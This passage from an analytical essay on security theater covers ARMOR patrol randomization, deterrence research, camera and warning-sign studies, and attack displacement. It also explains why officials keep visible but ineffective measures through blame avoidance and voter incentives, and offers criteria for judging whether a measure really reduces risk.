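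*Deployed ARMOR Protection* (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2008) describes software that makes this calculation for the real airport. In August 2007 the police began using ARMOR to place road checkpoints, and that November they began using it to assign dog patrols to terminals. The software treats the problem as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader, here the police, commits to a strategy and a follower observes it before choosing his own. The police don't know whether the follower is a smuggler, an ordinary criminal or a well-financed terrorist, so the program gives each type its own payoffs and a probability.

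The program looks for the mix of patrols that leaves the police best off after each type of attacker has chosen his best response. In the largest version, the police had 784 ways to deploy their dogs among seven terminals. An attacker could attack one terminal or none.

ARMOR then draws each schedule at random from the probabilities it has calculated. Pita and colleagues give an example with two checkpoints and three roads, where roads A and B matter much more than C. The police might guard A and B 70 percent of the time, A and C 15 percent, and B and C 15 percent. Even road C would have a checkpoint 30 percent of the time, so an attacker couldn't count on finding it open.

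Officers can overrule the schedule, for example when they have intelligence about a particular road. The program warns them when they force a combination it would almost never choose, or forbid one it would choose often. People are bad at being random, so too many changes would bring back the predictable habits the software is meant to prevent.

In the model, weighting the patrols helped more than doubling their number. On a Friday, three dog teams placed by ARMOR scored 1.37, while six teams placed with equal probability at every terminal scored −1.47. These scores depend on payoffs the designers chose, and they don't measure how many real attackers stayed away.

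The police made several arrests at ARMOR's checkpoints, typically of people trying to bring weapons in by car. Pita and colleagues acknowledge that this was not a controlled experiment, so the old schedule might have caught the same people. ARMOR is a weak measure because many roads may be open at any moment, but it is still a real one because an officer at a checkpoint can search the car.

### Certainty and severity

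Criminologists have found that the chance of getting caught deters people more than the severity of the punishment does. A review published by NSI (2024) ranks the likelihood of punishment first, its speed second and its severity last. It adds that people's estimates of the risk often, but not always, affect how frequently they break rules.

In the attacker's payoff formula, the certainty of getting caught matters slightly more than the severity of the punishment. At b = 0.10, G = 1 and K = 4, raising b by 10% (to 0.11) lowers the expected payoff by 0.05, while raising K by 10% lowers it by 0.04. The difference seems to be much larger in practice. The National Institute of Justice's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), which summarizes a 2013 review by the criminologist Daniel Nagin, calls the certainty of getting caught "a vastly more powerful deterrent than the punishment".

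*Deterrence*, Nagin's later restatement of that work, narrows the claim to the certainty of apprehension, because the research provides little evidence about what happens after an arrest. Apprehension itself may deter because people who are arrested can lose their reputation, their job or their family's respect whatever the sentence, in which case much of K comes with the arrest.

Nagin thinks police deter crime mainly as "sentinels", whose presence stops people from committing crimes. When German soldiers arrested the entire Danish police force in September 1944, street crimes such as robbery rose sharply, while fraud, which visible policing does less to prevent, changed less. In Washington, D.C., the police presence around the National Mall appears to have risen by about half during high terrorism alerts in 2002 and 2003, and crime there fell.

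Arrest figures don't measure a sentinel's effect. If a thief sees an officer and walks on, there is no crime to record and nobody to arrest. Covert tests don't measure this effect either.

Nagin's evidence is about police who can arrest people, so it doesn't show that a uniform alone would have the same effect. He describes an experiment in which the threat of a short jail term led people to pay overdue fines. He takes it as a reminder that the certainty of being caught deters people only if it leads to something unpleasant.

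Not every increase in b changes behavior. In a study by Randi Hjalmarsson that Nagin reviews, young American men raised their estimate of the chance of going to jail for car theft by 5.2 percentage points when they became legal adults. She found no convincing evidence that they committed fewer crimes. The formula predicts this result if most of them were already well above or well below their thresholds.

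### Security cameras

Eric Piza and his co-authors reviewed 40 years of research on security cameras in *CCTV Surveillance for Crime Prevention* (2019). They found a modest but significant decrease in crime, with the largest and most consistent effects in car parks. The review covered working cameras, which are a real security measure, though often a weak one.

Actively monitored cameras had larger effects than passive ones, and they worked better in combination with other measures, according to the Crime and Justice Research Alliance's *Surveillance for Crime Prevention*. A thief often can't tell whether anyone is watching, so monitoring should make little difference if only the sight of a camera mattered. The result therefore suggests that real detection adds to the effect, though places that pay for monitoring may differ in other ways.

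Studies of cameras can be misleading because towns don't install them at random. Alexandrie, in *Surveillance cameras and crime*, explains that this can make cameras look either more or less effective than they are. If a town installs cameras after an unusually bad year, crime would probably have fallen anyway. If it installs them because crime is on a lasting rise, the cameras may look useless even when they help.

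### Dummy cameras and warning signs

Dummy cameras test a bluff more directly. Poyner (1988), in *Video Cameras and Bus Vandalism*, studied a bus company in northern England that was spending about £250,000 a year repairing its double-deckers. In November 1985, the company fitted live cameras to one bus at its North Shields depot. The following August it added a second bus with live cameras and three with dummies. The depot ran about 80 buses, so about 75 had no camera.

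The bus company told local schoolchildren that every bus had a camera. Staff said that the driver's mirror for watching the top deck was one-way glass with a camera behind it. They also took children for a ride on a bus with a working camera and showed them the recording afterward. The recording showed the children that some cameras worked, and the story about the mirrors gave them reason to believe that buses without cameras had them too.

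Children who damaged a bus with a working camera were sometimes caught. Staff traced them by their school uniforms and showed the tape to their headteacher or parents. One father refused to believe that his daughter had written on a window in lipstick until he saw the recording, and then paid £25. Local television showed clips of vandals two months after the first camera was installed.

By May 1987 the depot was repairing a third as many seats as a year earlier, and it had cut its bus cleaners from six to two. Damage fell across all 80 buses, and Poyner found no sign that vandals had moved from buses with cameras to buses without them. The cameras and school visits cost about £20,000 over the year. Poyner estimated savings of £17,000 on seats and perhaps £30,000 on cleaners.

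Two of the 80 buses were live, so a vandal who boarded at random had a 1 in 40 chance of being on one. The chance was probably higher for schoolchildren, because the company ran its first live bus on problem routes. But the driver had to switch on the recorder, which could record from only one of the two cameras at a time. The children apparently thought the risk was high when it was actually low.

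The study can't show how much the dummy cameras contributed. Repair records began only in 1986, after the first live bus was introduced, and Poyner had no comparison depot. The school visits also encouraged children to respect the buses and staff, which may have reduced the damage by itself. Poyner warned that the children might eventually learn which buses had cameras and behave worse on the others. He studied a bluff backed by some real detection, and it met most of the conditions for lasting.

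Warning signs are closer to an empty measure. Nettle, Nott and Bateson (2012), in *‘Cycle Thieves, We Are Watching You’*, put up signs at the three places on Newcastle University's campus with the most bicycle thefts. The signs showed a pair of staring eyes, the words of the title and the logo of the local police. The campus already had cameras and patrols, and the university added no more.

Thefts at the three places fell from 39 in the year before the signs to 15 in the year after, but rose from 31 to 51 elsewhere on campus. Most of the thieves seem to have moved to other racks, often only a few hundred meters away. The 20 additional thefts elsewhere offset 83 percent of the 24 that the signs apparently prevented. Choosing the racks with the most thefts may have exaggerated both changes, although thefts at these three had been high for several years.

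The effect didn't fade within the year, with eight thefts near the signs in the first six months and seven in the next six. Thieves may have reacted to the eyes without thinking, or each thief may have come only once and had no chance to learn. Nettle and colleagues suggest combining cheap signs with occasional real surveillance, so that thieves sometimes see evidence that someone is watching.

*The new normal of web camera theft on campus during COVID-19* (Chernoff, 2021) reports a randomized trial at a university in Louisiana. Signs went up in 52 classrooms, and another 52 had none. Over a 16-week semester, thieves took web cameras from 5 of the rooms with signs and 14 of the rooms without, a difference that chance alone would rarely produce.

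Random assignment rules out bias from having chosen the worst rooms, but it doesn't rule out displacement. A thief who saw a sign in one classroom could have stolen the camera from the room next door, which would have raised the count in the comparison group. The signs are also better described as a very weak measure than as a pure bluff, because they read "Help Prevent Campus Theft" and might have made students and staff more watchful.

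### Hijackers and displacement

The payoff formula is based on the assumption that the attacker would otherwise stay at home. Often he can attack something else, and he will choose the option with the highest expected payoff. In the earlier example, an attacker who knew how weak the checkpoint was expected a payoff of 0.75. Suppose he could also attack an embassy, where success is worth 0.8 to him, failure is worth −4 and he puts the chance of getting caught at 0.1. His expected payoff there is 0.72 − 0.40 = 0.32, so he prefers the airport. If a bluff convinces him that the checkpoint catches 30 percent of attackers, he switches to the embassy.

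Terrorists seem to switch between kinds of attack. In *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (1993), Enders and Sandler analyzed quarterly figures on international terrorism from 1968 to 1988 to see how six policies affected different kinds of attack. Metal detectors in airports reduced hijackings and incidents involving diplomats, but barricade sieges, kidnappings and assassinations increased. In the University of Alabama's *For Terrorists, It’s All About Resources*, Enders explains that terrorist groups economize on scarce resources much as a business does, so they move to a similar kind of attack when one starts to require more of them.

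Metal detectors provide real protection because they find guns. *Testing a Rational Choice Model*, a study of hijackings with different motives, found that new attempts became less likely when metal detectors and police at checkpoints made hijackers more certain to be caught. The study can't show how much of the drop came from fear of the detectors and how much from the detectors finding weapons. Public Safety Canada, summarizing a systematic review of counterterrorism research, reports the same fall in hijackings and a possible shift to other attacks. It cautions that there is almost no high-quality research on whether counterterrorism measures work.

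A defense doesn't always displace crime, and sometimes it protects places beyond its reach, as happened on the buses. Armitage, Smyth and Pease found in *Burnley CCTV Evaluation* that crime fell where an English town installed working cameras and did not move to neighboring areas, which also benefited somewhat. Nagin reports similar results for extra police patrols on the streets with the most crime. Newcastle's signs may have failed in this respect because thieves could see where they ended, while the children didn't know which buses had cameras.

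A measure's total effect on risk therefore has to include the people it deters as well as those it catches. Let m be the share of attackers who stay away, and let r again be the share of the averted harm that returns through displacement. If every attack does the same harm, the share of the risk that the measure removes is

e = m·(1 − r) + (1 − m)·d

Suppose a checkpoint catches 5 percent of the attackers who try it, but deters half of all would-be attackers, and half of the harm deterred shifts elsewhere. Then e is 0.25 + 0.025, or 27.5 percent, and deterrence provides ten times as much protection as detection. If 83 percent of the harm shifts elsewhere, as it did around the bicycle racks, e falls to about 11 percent. If attackers learn how few the checkpoint catches and are no longer deterred, e is 5 percent.

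## Why officials and agencies keep measures that do not work

Officials who decide whether to keep a security measure bear almost none of the burden it imposes, but they may lose their jobs if they drop it and an attack follows. Keeping the measure can therefore benefit them even when it leaves the public worse off.

### The official's own calculation

Suppose an attack that would do $10 billion of damage has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year. The expected loss is $10 million a year. A measure that costs the public $100 million a year and removes 1 percent of the risk prevents an expected $100,000 of damage a year, or one dollar for every thousand spent.

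The official who approves it is one taxpayer among perhaps 150 million, so his own share of the bill is about 67 cents. Let A be the cost to him if an attack happens after he turned the measure down, and B the cost to him if an attack happens even though he adopted it. His expected gain from adopting it is

p·A − p·(1 − e)·B = p·(A − B) + p·e·B

where p is again the yearly chance of an attack and e the share of the risk that the measure removes. Suppose A is $2 million in lost earnings and reputation, while B is only $200,000 because he can tell an inquiry that he did what he could. Adopting the measure is then worth $1,802 a year to him. Of that, $1,800 comes from having something to tell the inquiry and $2 from making an attack less likely. He would gain almost as much if the measure did nothing.

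For the same $100 million, the government could hire investigators who would remove 40 percent of the risk. They wouldn't pay for themselves either, but they would be worth $4 million a year to the public, forty times as much as the visible measure. If nobody outside the agency knows about the investigators, the official still faces the full $2 million of blame after an attack, so they are worth only p·e·A to him, or $800 a year. He is therefore better off with the visible measure, and would prefer the investigators only if they removed more than 90 percent of the risk.

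Blame avoidance means choosing an action because it protects the chooser from blame, whatever it does for the public. An official who does this may sincerely believe in the measure, since he has little reason to look for evidence against it.

### Why removal is harder than adoption

After an attack, an official who removed a measure is easier to blame than one who never adopted it, because reporters can find his signed and dated order, while the blame for never adopting it is shared with everyone else who failed to think of it. Suppose this raises the cost of that blame to him from $2 million to $5 million. His expected cost is then $198 a year if he keeps the measure and $5,000 if he removes it. Removing it therefore loses him about $4,800 a year, more than two and a half times what he gained by adopting it. The public would save nearly $100 million a year, but few passengers will base their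 vote on spending 20 seconds less in line.

The no-fly list, which bars people from boarding aircraft, is an extreme case. Schneier argues in *CYA Security* (2007; CYA stands for "cover your ass") that nobody at TSA will risk their career by removing a name that might, however remote the possibility, belong to the next terrorist. Leaving an innocent person on the list keeps that person from flying but does the official no harm.

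Officials sometimes remove measures, as TSA did with most of its lighter ban in 2007 and with the shoe rule in 2025. Removing a measure is easier when they can say that something better has replaced it, as Noem did when she credited new technology for the shoe change. CBS News reported that after auditors questioned that claim, the department barred wider distribution of their key finding without her written permission.

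### Blame in politics

The political scientist R. Kent Weaver argued in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (1986) that politicians usually care more about avoiding blame than about claiming credit, because voters react more strongly to losses than to gains of the same size. Politicians respond by passing decisions to someone else, finding a scapegoat or backing whatever is popular. Sometimes they give up their own discretion so that nobody can blame them for how they used it. Security officials have especially few chances to claim credit, because they can rarely show that they prevented an attack.

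Christopher Hood, a British scholar of government, sorted such tactics into three kinds in *The Blame Game* (2011). Officials can change how the public sees an event, for example by offering excuses or drawing attention to something else. They can shift responsibility to another organization. Or they can choose policies and procedures that expose them to the least blame, such as a fixed protocol in place of individual judgment. If a bomber gets past a screener, it is easier for him to show that he followed the protocol than to defend his own judgment.

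Schneier's main example is from Boston, where a marketing campaign for a cartoon put blinking signs on bridges and in other busy places in January 2007. The police took them for bombs, shut down parts of the city and spent more than $1 million on the response, although the signs had been up for two weeks before anyone noticed. Schneier thinks the police overreacted because the signs looked strange. Nobody would ask why the police hadn't spotted a backpack before it blew up in a crowded movie theater, but if a device with wires and blinking lights turned out to be a bomb, there would be inquiries and demands for resignations. In the notation above, A is much larger for the blinking sign than for the backpack, even if the backpack is more likely to be a bomb.

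He explains security spending at the Olympics and the Oscars the same way. The people in charge could return some of the money to fund general defenses that protect more people, but they would lose their jobs if their event were then attacked.

These are anecdotes, and other motives could explain them too. One reader of Schneier's essay pointed out that a bomb hidden in a microwave oven had killed a state trooper, so the police have reason to investigate odd objects. Another, Jeremiah Blatz, suggested that aviation officials were treating terrorism like accidents. After a crash, investigators find the cause and regulators write a rule to prevent a repeat, which works well because the causes of accidents don't adapt to the rule. An official who applied the same habit to terrorism would ban whatever the last attacker used, even if he weren't worried about his career. But he would also respond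 to attacks that got little publicity, which an official who feared blame could ignore.

### Voters reward what they can see

Elected officials have an incentive to favor visible measures even if voters are sensible. *Politics and the Suboptimal Provision of Counterterror* (Bueno de Mesquita, 2007) models a government, its voters and a terrorist organization. The government can spend on defenses that voters can observe, such as screening against hijackers, which each work against one tactic. It can also spend on general counterterrorism that voters can't observe, such as intelligence, which works against many tactics. In the model, the government's preferences differ from the voters', for example because it wants to spend some of the money on something else. Terrorists can switch tactics when one becomes harder.

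The voters' difficulty is that they can't check whether the government paid for intelligence. Suppose the spending would cut the chance of an attack during the government's term from 10 percent to 8 percent, and voters start out thinking it equally likely that the government spent the money on intelligence or on something else. If the term passes without an attack, the chance that it went to intelligence is

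0.92/(0.92 + 0.90) ≈ 50.5 percent

Voters learn almost nothing from a term without an attack. After an attack the figure falls to 44 percent, which is also weak evidence. But voters can see whether an airport has scanners, so they can base their votes on that.

In Bueno de Mesquita's model, voters reward defenses they can see, so the government spends more on these than would be best for security. Terrorists make the loss worse by switching to tactics that these defenses don't stop, whereas a general measure would still work after the switch. The model predicts that governments will neglect useful measures that voters can't see, and will neglect them more where their interests differ more from the voters'. The visible measures needn't be useless, since a scanner that voters reward may work well against one kind of bomb. For the model to explain security theater, voters must also overrate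 what visible measures do.

Governments spend both on preparing for natural disasters and on helping afterward, so researchers can compare how voters respond to each. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) found that American voters reward the president's party for relief spending but not for preparedness spending.

They combined federal spending records with results from the presidential elections of 1988 to 2004 in the country's 3,141 counties. Relief consisted mostly of direct payments, such as compensation to farmers for lost crops. Preparedness included flood protection, training for firefighters and plans for earthquakes and hurricanes, and they counted what the government spent on it in the three years before each election. Their statistical model allowed for lasting differences between counties and for national swings between elections, so they could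 test whether the president's party did better than usual in a county that had received more money than usual. It did when the money was for relief, but they found no response on average to spending on preparedness.

Preparedness spending wins no votes, even though Healy and Malhotra estimated that each dollar prevented an average of more than $7 of damage in a single election cycle and about $15 in total. Further spending might prevent less damage per dollar than past projects did, but it would have to prevent far less before it stopped being worthwhile.

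Healy and Malhotra offer several explanations for the voters' response. A relief check goes to one household, while a levee protects the whole town. Newspapers cover rescues more than drainage works. The flood that tests a levee may come after the president has left office, and even then nobody can see the damage it prevented. Voters may also care too little about the future. The data don't establish which of these matters most, though the remedy depends on it. *Learning about Voter Rationality* (2023) distinguishes research on whether voters are sufficiently informed from later research on whether they are sufficiently rational. Better information would help voters who don't know about the levee, but not those who know and don't care.

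The results apply only partly to security. A preference for private payments may explain some of the votes for relief, but it can't explain travelers' support for a checkpoint, which pays them nothing. But travelers are even less likely than flood victims to learn what a hidden measure prevented, because attacks are rarer than floods. Schneier likewise thinks the counterterrorism measures that work are largely invisible and don't help politicians at election time.

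### Airport workers' badges

Passengers see the checkpoint but not the background checks on baggage handlers and other workers in the secure areas behind it. Roth (2016) told a House committee that TSA and the airport operators have to complete these checks before a worker gets a badge for those areas.

On November 4, 2026, the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general reported that airports had issued badges before TSA finished vetting the workers. According to Biometric Update's *TSA moves toward FBI national security checks as audit exposes identity failures*, one worker received a badge on November 27, 2023. Sixteen days later, TSA sent the airport a notice not to issue it, but the badge stayed active until May 24, 2024. TSA objected because the worker hadn't shown that he was eligible to work in the United States. Nothing suggested that he was planning an attack, but the same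 failure would have left a more dangerous person with a badge.

The auditors also compared five airports' records on 457 workers with TSA's data, and found inconsistencies in identities, badge records and levels of access. A wrong name or number can lead TSA to vet the wrong person. The FBI runs a program that alerts subscribers if an enrolled worker later gets a criminal record, and 451 of the 457 should have been in it. Some weren't enrolled, and the auditors couldn't establish the status of another 51 because the airports no longer had their records.

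Some airports broke the rules for up to 1,082 days, nearly three years, because TSA had no adequate way to ensure that it recorded, investigated and resolved violations. TSA failed to enforce its rules at about 20 airports, according to *Airport workers got security badges before TSA completed background checks, watchdog finds* (Newhouse, 2026). No airport operator received a fine, according to *TSA Let Uncleared Airport Workers Access Secure Areas, Watchdog Finds* (2026) in Bureaucracy Times, a small online outlet.

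TSA attributed the faulty records partly to data-entry errors by airport operators and their contractors, and it may well be right. But when one organization vets workers and another issues their badges, each can blame the other, as Hood would expect.

The badge case illustrates Bueno de Mesquita's model but doesn't test it, because it is a single case that came to notice after something had gone wrong. TSA also did badly at the checkpoint, where everyone can see its officers working, so general mismanagement could explain both failures. Some hidden checks have worked better. DHS OIG (2015), the inspector general's office, judged TSA's vetting of airport workers for links to terrorism "generally effective". TSA rechecked workers every time the government updated its watch list, although it missed 73 people because it wasn't authorized to receive all the relevant information. Its checks on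 criminal records and the right to work were weaker. Passengers see none of these checks, so visibility can't explain why some worked better than others.

Publicity drew attention to badges at least once. After national news outlets reported in February 2015 that badges were missing, the DHS inspector general's office began the inspection described in *TSA Could Improve Its Oversight of Airport Controls over Access Media Badges* (2016). Properly testing the model would require figures on spending and effectiveness for many measures over many years, including some that suddenly became visible to voters. If the model is right, spending on these newly visible measures should rise even when the risk hasn't changed.

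### Companies, insurers and vendors

Company managers answer to courts, insurers and customers rather than voters. Liability in particular encourages them to defend against the last attack. *Protecting Against Yesterday's Threats* (2007), a post on a legal blog, explains that a case often depends on whether the harm was foreseeable and whether the company took reasonable care. A company that ignored a known method of attack will struggle to win on either point. An unusual defense against an attack that nobody has tried yet offers much less legal protection, even if it would prevent more harm.

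Insurance conditions can also lead organizations to keep measures that do little. Suppose a company has a 1 in 50 chance each year of a $2 million loss, and its insurer will pay only if the staff take an annual security course. The course costs $10,000 and removes 1 percent of the risk, so it prevents $400 of expected loss a year. The company will still run it, because otherwise it might have to cover the $2 million itself.

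An insurer pays for its customers' losses, so it has more reason than voters to find out which security measures reduce them, and it has claims records from many customers. But if it requires the same measure of everyone, it can't tell whether the measure helps. It would learn more by waiving the requirement for a random sample of customers.

Customers have trouble rewarding good security when they can't recognize it. Schneier (2007) argued that vendors of security products have little incentive to invest in quality if they can't prove it to buyers, and that those who do invest tend to fail. His essay draws on the economics of used cars, where sellers know which cars are bad and buyers don't. Suppose a good encrypted drive costs $50 to make and is worth $80 to a buyer, while a bad one costs $20 and is worth $25. If a third of the drives are good and buyers can't tell which, they will pay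 about $43 for any drive. The makers of good drives lose about $7 on each and leave the market. Only bad drives remain, at $25, although buyers would have paid $60 for a good one they could recognize.

Security staff inside a company can have the same problem. Mike Sherwood, another reader who commented on *CYA Security*, wrote that when a well-run IT department prevents trouble, managers conclude that they can cut its budget, while a badly run one looks busy and useful because it is at people's desks every day fixing problems. This is only one person's impression, but it matches what Healy and Malhotra found about relief and preparedness.

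### When fear of blame protects people

Officials who faced no blame for an attack might do too little to prevent one. Some measures that officials adopt to avoid blame also work, because attackers often copy earlier attacks. Readers of Schneier's essays raised this objection several times. One wondered how many people who couldn't invent a method of attack would copy one from the news if nobody screened for it. *Protecting Against Yesterday's Threats* also defends learning from the past, but accepts that companies should try to anticipate new threats too.

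The objection is strongest where attacks are common and easy to repeat. Intruders can keep using an old software flaw against any company that hasn't fixed it, so a manager who installs updates only because he fears a lawsuit still protects his customers. The objection is weaker for terrorism, where there are few attackers and many possible targets. Even so, knowing that screeners were checking shoes may have discouraged imitators more than Reid's failure did, though no one has measured how many people it deterred.

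An official's fear of blame is harmful when the blame depends on whether he adopted the measure. If the public blamed him equally for an attack either way, A and B would be the same and his gain would be p·e·A. With A at $2 million, the visible measure would be worth $20 a year to him and the investigators would be worth $800, a ratio of 40 to 1, the same as for the public. He would still be acting out of self-interest, but he would choose the measure that removes more risk.

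### How to tie blame to results

Simply punishing officials after an attack wouldn't achieve this, because attacks are too rare. If the chance of an attack is 1 in 1,000 each year, an official who removes none of the risk has a 98.0 percent chance of getting through 20 years without one, and an official who removes 40 percent of the risk has a 98.8 percent chance. Their records will almost certainly look the same, and if an attack happens, it may well happen under the better official.

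Independent tests give results much sooner. If one checkpoint catches half of all covert testers and another catches 30 percent, 200 tests at each should produce about 100 detections at the first and 60 at the second. Chance would almost never reverse a gap that large. The testers need to report to someone other than the official they are testing, since TSA's own staff had produced flattering results. They also need to keep changing their methods, or the agency will prepare for the test and the audits will become security theater themselves. Officials should be held responsible mainly for failing to fix weaknesses they know about. Otherwise they have reason to discourage testing.

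Published results let voters reward security measures they cannot see, at least if someone reports the results. Healy and Malhotra cite Berry and Howell (2007), who found that voters turned against school board members when test scores fell, but only when the media had made education an issue. Publication can also help attackers, and a published failure rate would end any deterrence that depended on bluffing. The badge audit suggests a compromise. Its public version gives the longest time that violations lasted but omits the number of workers with faulty records. Agencies could similarly publish how many known checkpoint weaknesses they had fixed and how long the repairs took, while giving Congress the failure rates in private.

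An official also needs protection when he makes a sensible choice and an attack happens anyway. A reader of *CYA Security* imagined an official explaining that he had put more effort into a 5 percent risk than a 1 percent risk, and a reporter replying that he was obviously wrong because the 1 percent risk had happened. The official's best defense is an estimate written before the attack that lists the risks he considered, the cost of each measure and the reasons for his choice. An inquiry can then judge whether the estimate was reasonable at the time.

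Expiry dates make removing a rule less risky for officials. If a rule ends after three years unless someone renews it, nobody has to sign an order removing it, and whoever wants to keep it has to argue that it works. Politicians would be giving up discretion to escape blame, as Weaver described, but in a way that benefits the public. Expiry dates won't help if officials can renew a rule just by citing a continuing threat, because refusing to renew it would then be as risky for them as removing it is now. The law would have to require an independent estimate of the rule's marginal effect before each renewal.

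None of these arrangements makes the official bear the cost. Schneier proposes a national policy based on realistic threat assessments, since he doesn't expect the Boston police or the head of security at the Oscars to weigh their own needs against everyone else's. A single budget for several measures would help. An official who paid for both the checkpoint and the badge checks out of the same $100 million would have to give up one protection to buy another. The budget should also count passengers' time, because otherwise officials will favor measures that make travelers wait over those that require hiring staff.

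## How to tell theater from imperfect protection

Many measures are worth having even though an attacker can beat them. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Schneier noted that he could easily get around airlines' demand for a negative test, for example by changing the date on an old one. This didn't alarm him, and he expected such flawed measures to help end the pandemic. A rule that most passengers follow honestly keeps many infected people off aircraft, but it is a poor defense against a terrorist, who, unlike a virus, looks for loopholes and needs only one forged document.

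What separates imperfect protection from theater is the size of e, the share of the risk that a measure removes. Outsiders can seldom measure e, but seven questions help them judge whether it is close to zero:

1. Is there a stated threat model?
2. Is there a causal path from the measure to a lower risk?
3. What is the measure's marginal effect?
4. Could any result show that it fails?
5. Has someone with an interest in beating it tested it?
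6. Did bad results change anything?
7. Would anyone keep it if nobody could see it?

The questions aren't equally important. A measure that has no way to reduce the risk won't protect anyone, whatever the other answers are, but an untested measure may still work well.

### Schneier's five steps

Schneier (2002), in *Crypto-Gram*, his monthly newsletter, offered the public a five-step way to judge any security measure:

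1. Identify the problem that the measure solves.
2. Ask how well it solves that problem.
3. Look for new security problems that it creates.
4. Count its costs, both economic and social.
5. Decide whether it is worth those costs.

A year later, *Beyond Fear* rearranged the steps into five questions: what assets need protecting, what the risks to them are, how well the measure reduces those risks, what other risks it causes and what trade-offs it requires. A checkpoint, for example, can cause a new risk by making an unscreened crowd wait in line.

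When Schneier applied the steps to the airline security measures introduced since September 11, he found that only stronger cockpit doors and persuading passengers to fight back had real value. He placed the rest somewhere between a marginal improvement and a placebo.

He had called his method foolproof. A reader, John Sforza, replied in the next issue that the steps were good practice, centuries old, but not foolproof. The second step is the hard one, because the people who know most about a measure often gain from keeping it. In a passage from *Beyond Fear* quoted in *Review of Beyond Fear* (2003), Schneier acknowledges that everyone involved in a security decision has an agenda, often unrelated to security.

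The question about the threat model belongs to Schneier's first step, and the questions about the causal path and marginal effect belong to his second. The remaining four test whether there are good grounds for the second step's answer. Side effects and costs affect whether a measure is worth keeping, but they don't make it theater. As Schneier points out, banning commercial aircraft would prevent hijackings, but nobody would accept losing air travel to achieve that.

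### The threat and the path to stopping it

Asking for a threat model exposes measures that nobody can explain. Schneier complained in 2002 that national ID cards were a solution without a clear problem. But a sponsor can state a threat so vaguely ("a sufficiently motivated attacker") that no evidence bears on it, or so narrowly that the measure is bound to look good.

The American government banned cigarette lighters in aircraft after Richard Reid's failed shoe bombing. The ban would have stopped only an attacker who planned to light a bomb and had no other way to do it. When Kip Hawley dropped most of the ban in 2007, he said that terrorists could use small batteries instead, according to *Everything We Know About Security Is Wrong*. The ban did little, even though the danger Reid posed was real.

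A causal path is the chain of events by which a measure would stop an attacker. Schneier's example of a broken path is a no-fly zone around a nuclear reactor. The zone helps only if a hijacker respects it, which he won't, or if it is large enough for defenders to react after he enters.

Checking IDs doesn't make a building safer either, because a license alone doesn't reveal its holder's intentions. In a passage reproduced by Boing Boing (2004), Schneier explains that guards would like a card that did. Since no such card exists, they check identity and hope to predict intentions from it.

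A measure that looks convincing can also fail at one step. *When ‘Security Theater’ Makes (Perverse) Sense* (2004) quotes Schneier's account of visiting a Wall Street financial company where everyone had to put their bags through an X-ray machine. A guard watched the screen, but nobody watched the people, so no one noticed when Schneier walked past without putting his bag on the machine. The machine may still have worked very well on the bags it scanned.

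A security measure may fail because guards stop responding to its alarms. *Review of Beyond Fear* repeats Schneier's example of a face-recognition system at a football stadium that is 99.9 percent accurate. It would wrongly flag 75 people at each game and find a real terrorist once in 133 games, or about 10,000 false alarms for each real one. Schneier expects the guards to start ignoring the system long before it finds a terrorist.

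This question can also make a useful measure look useless if the analyst considers only one way it could protect people or property. A camera that nobody monitors can't lead a guard to a thief, but it may deter the thief.

### What another layer adds

Officials often defend a weak measure as one layer among several. Suppose an airport has three layers that each catch 30 percent of attackers. If the layers fail independently, an attacker gets past all of them with a probability of

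0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343

so together they catch about 66 percent. If they fail together, so that an attacker who beats one beats them all, they catch only 30 percent. This could happen if all three look for metal and some attackers carry none.

Most real defenses fall somewhere between layers that fail independently and layers that all miss the same attackers. Suppose half the attackers use a method that none of three layers can detect, and each layer independently catches 60 percent of the rest. Each layer catches 30 percent of all attackers, but the three together catch 0.5 × (1 − 0.4³), or 47 percent. Layers can also catch more than independent ones would if each covers what the others miss.

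| How the layers fail | Caught by two layers | Caught by three layers | Marginal effect of the third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each catches a different 30% of attackers | 60% | 90% | 30 points |
| Independently | 51% | 66% | 15 points |
| Half the attackers can beat every layer | 42% | 47% | 5 points |
| Together | 30% | 30% | None |

A layer that catches 30 percent when tested alone can add 30 percentage points of protection or none, depending on what the other layers catch. An agency defending a layer has to show what that layer catches that the others miss.

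A measure with no marginal effect isn't always useless. Suppose a shop has two locks on its back door, and each would stop the same burglars. Neither has any marginal effect while the other is there. The owner can remove one without losing protection, but if he evaluates each lock separately and removes both, the door is unprotected. An evaluator has to work out a measure's marginal effect against the measures that will remain, and check that those measures work.

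### Claims that no observation can refute

The philosopher Karl Popper held that a claim is scientific only if some observation could refute it. In *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (2016), Microsoft researcher Cormac Herley applies this standard to security advice and argues that no observation can refute a claim of the form "you are insecure unless you do X".

He argues that one successful attack shows that a system is insecure, but no number of years without one shows that it is secure, because an attack may still come. Claiming that a measure is necessary means claiming that every secure system uses it. To refute that, someone would have to find a secure system that doesn't use the measure, which is impossible because nobody can observe that a system is secure.

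The argument works for any X. Neither "you are insecure unless you paint your server green" nor "you are insecure unless you install updates" can be refuted. Herley had used a password of six lowercase letters at a major online retailer for 15 years without trouble. That doesn't refute the advice to use a longer one, since someone could still guess his password tomorrow.

The claim "if you do X, you are secure" is easy to refute, because one successful attack on a system that uses X disproves it. People often move from this claim to a stronger one, that everyone needs X, without noticing. They find a measure that stops an attack, then say that everyone needs it, although something else might stop the attack just as well.

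Herley considers several ways to rescue the claim that a measure X is necessary. A defender could say that an attack *can* happen without X, but that is true of any possible attack, so it supports every measure equally. The defender could also define security as meeting a standard, such as a password withstanding a certain number of guesses. A longer password is then more secure by definition, but it may not reduce account theft, since that depends on whether anyone tries to guess the passwords.

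A reader of Schneier's *The Unfalsifiability of Security Claims* (2016), a blog post about the paper, objected that security is a spectrum and not a yes-or-no condition. Herley's paper covers this case. If the claim is only that X improves security, researchers can compare people who use X with people who don't. A better outcome for the users supports the claim. If there is no difference, a defender of X still has three replies:

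- X may be a backup. Passengers on ships with and without lifeboats have the same experience until a ship sinks.
- Attackers may not have discovered the weakness that X covers, or may have an easier way in for now.
- The attack may be too rare for the study to detect a difference.

All three replies can be true. Suppose an attack hits one user in a million each year and X halves that risk. By the usual statistical standards, a one-year study would need about 47 million people in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the benefit. But if a defender can always use one of these replies, no result can refute the claim that X improves security.

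### How unneeded measures pile up

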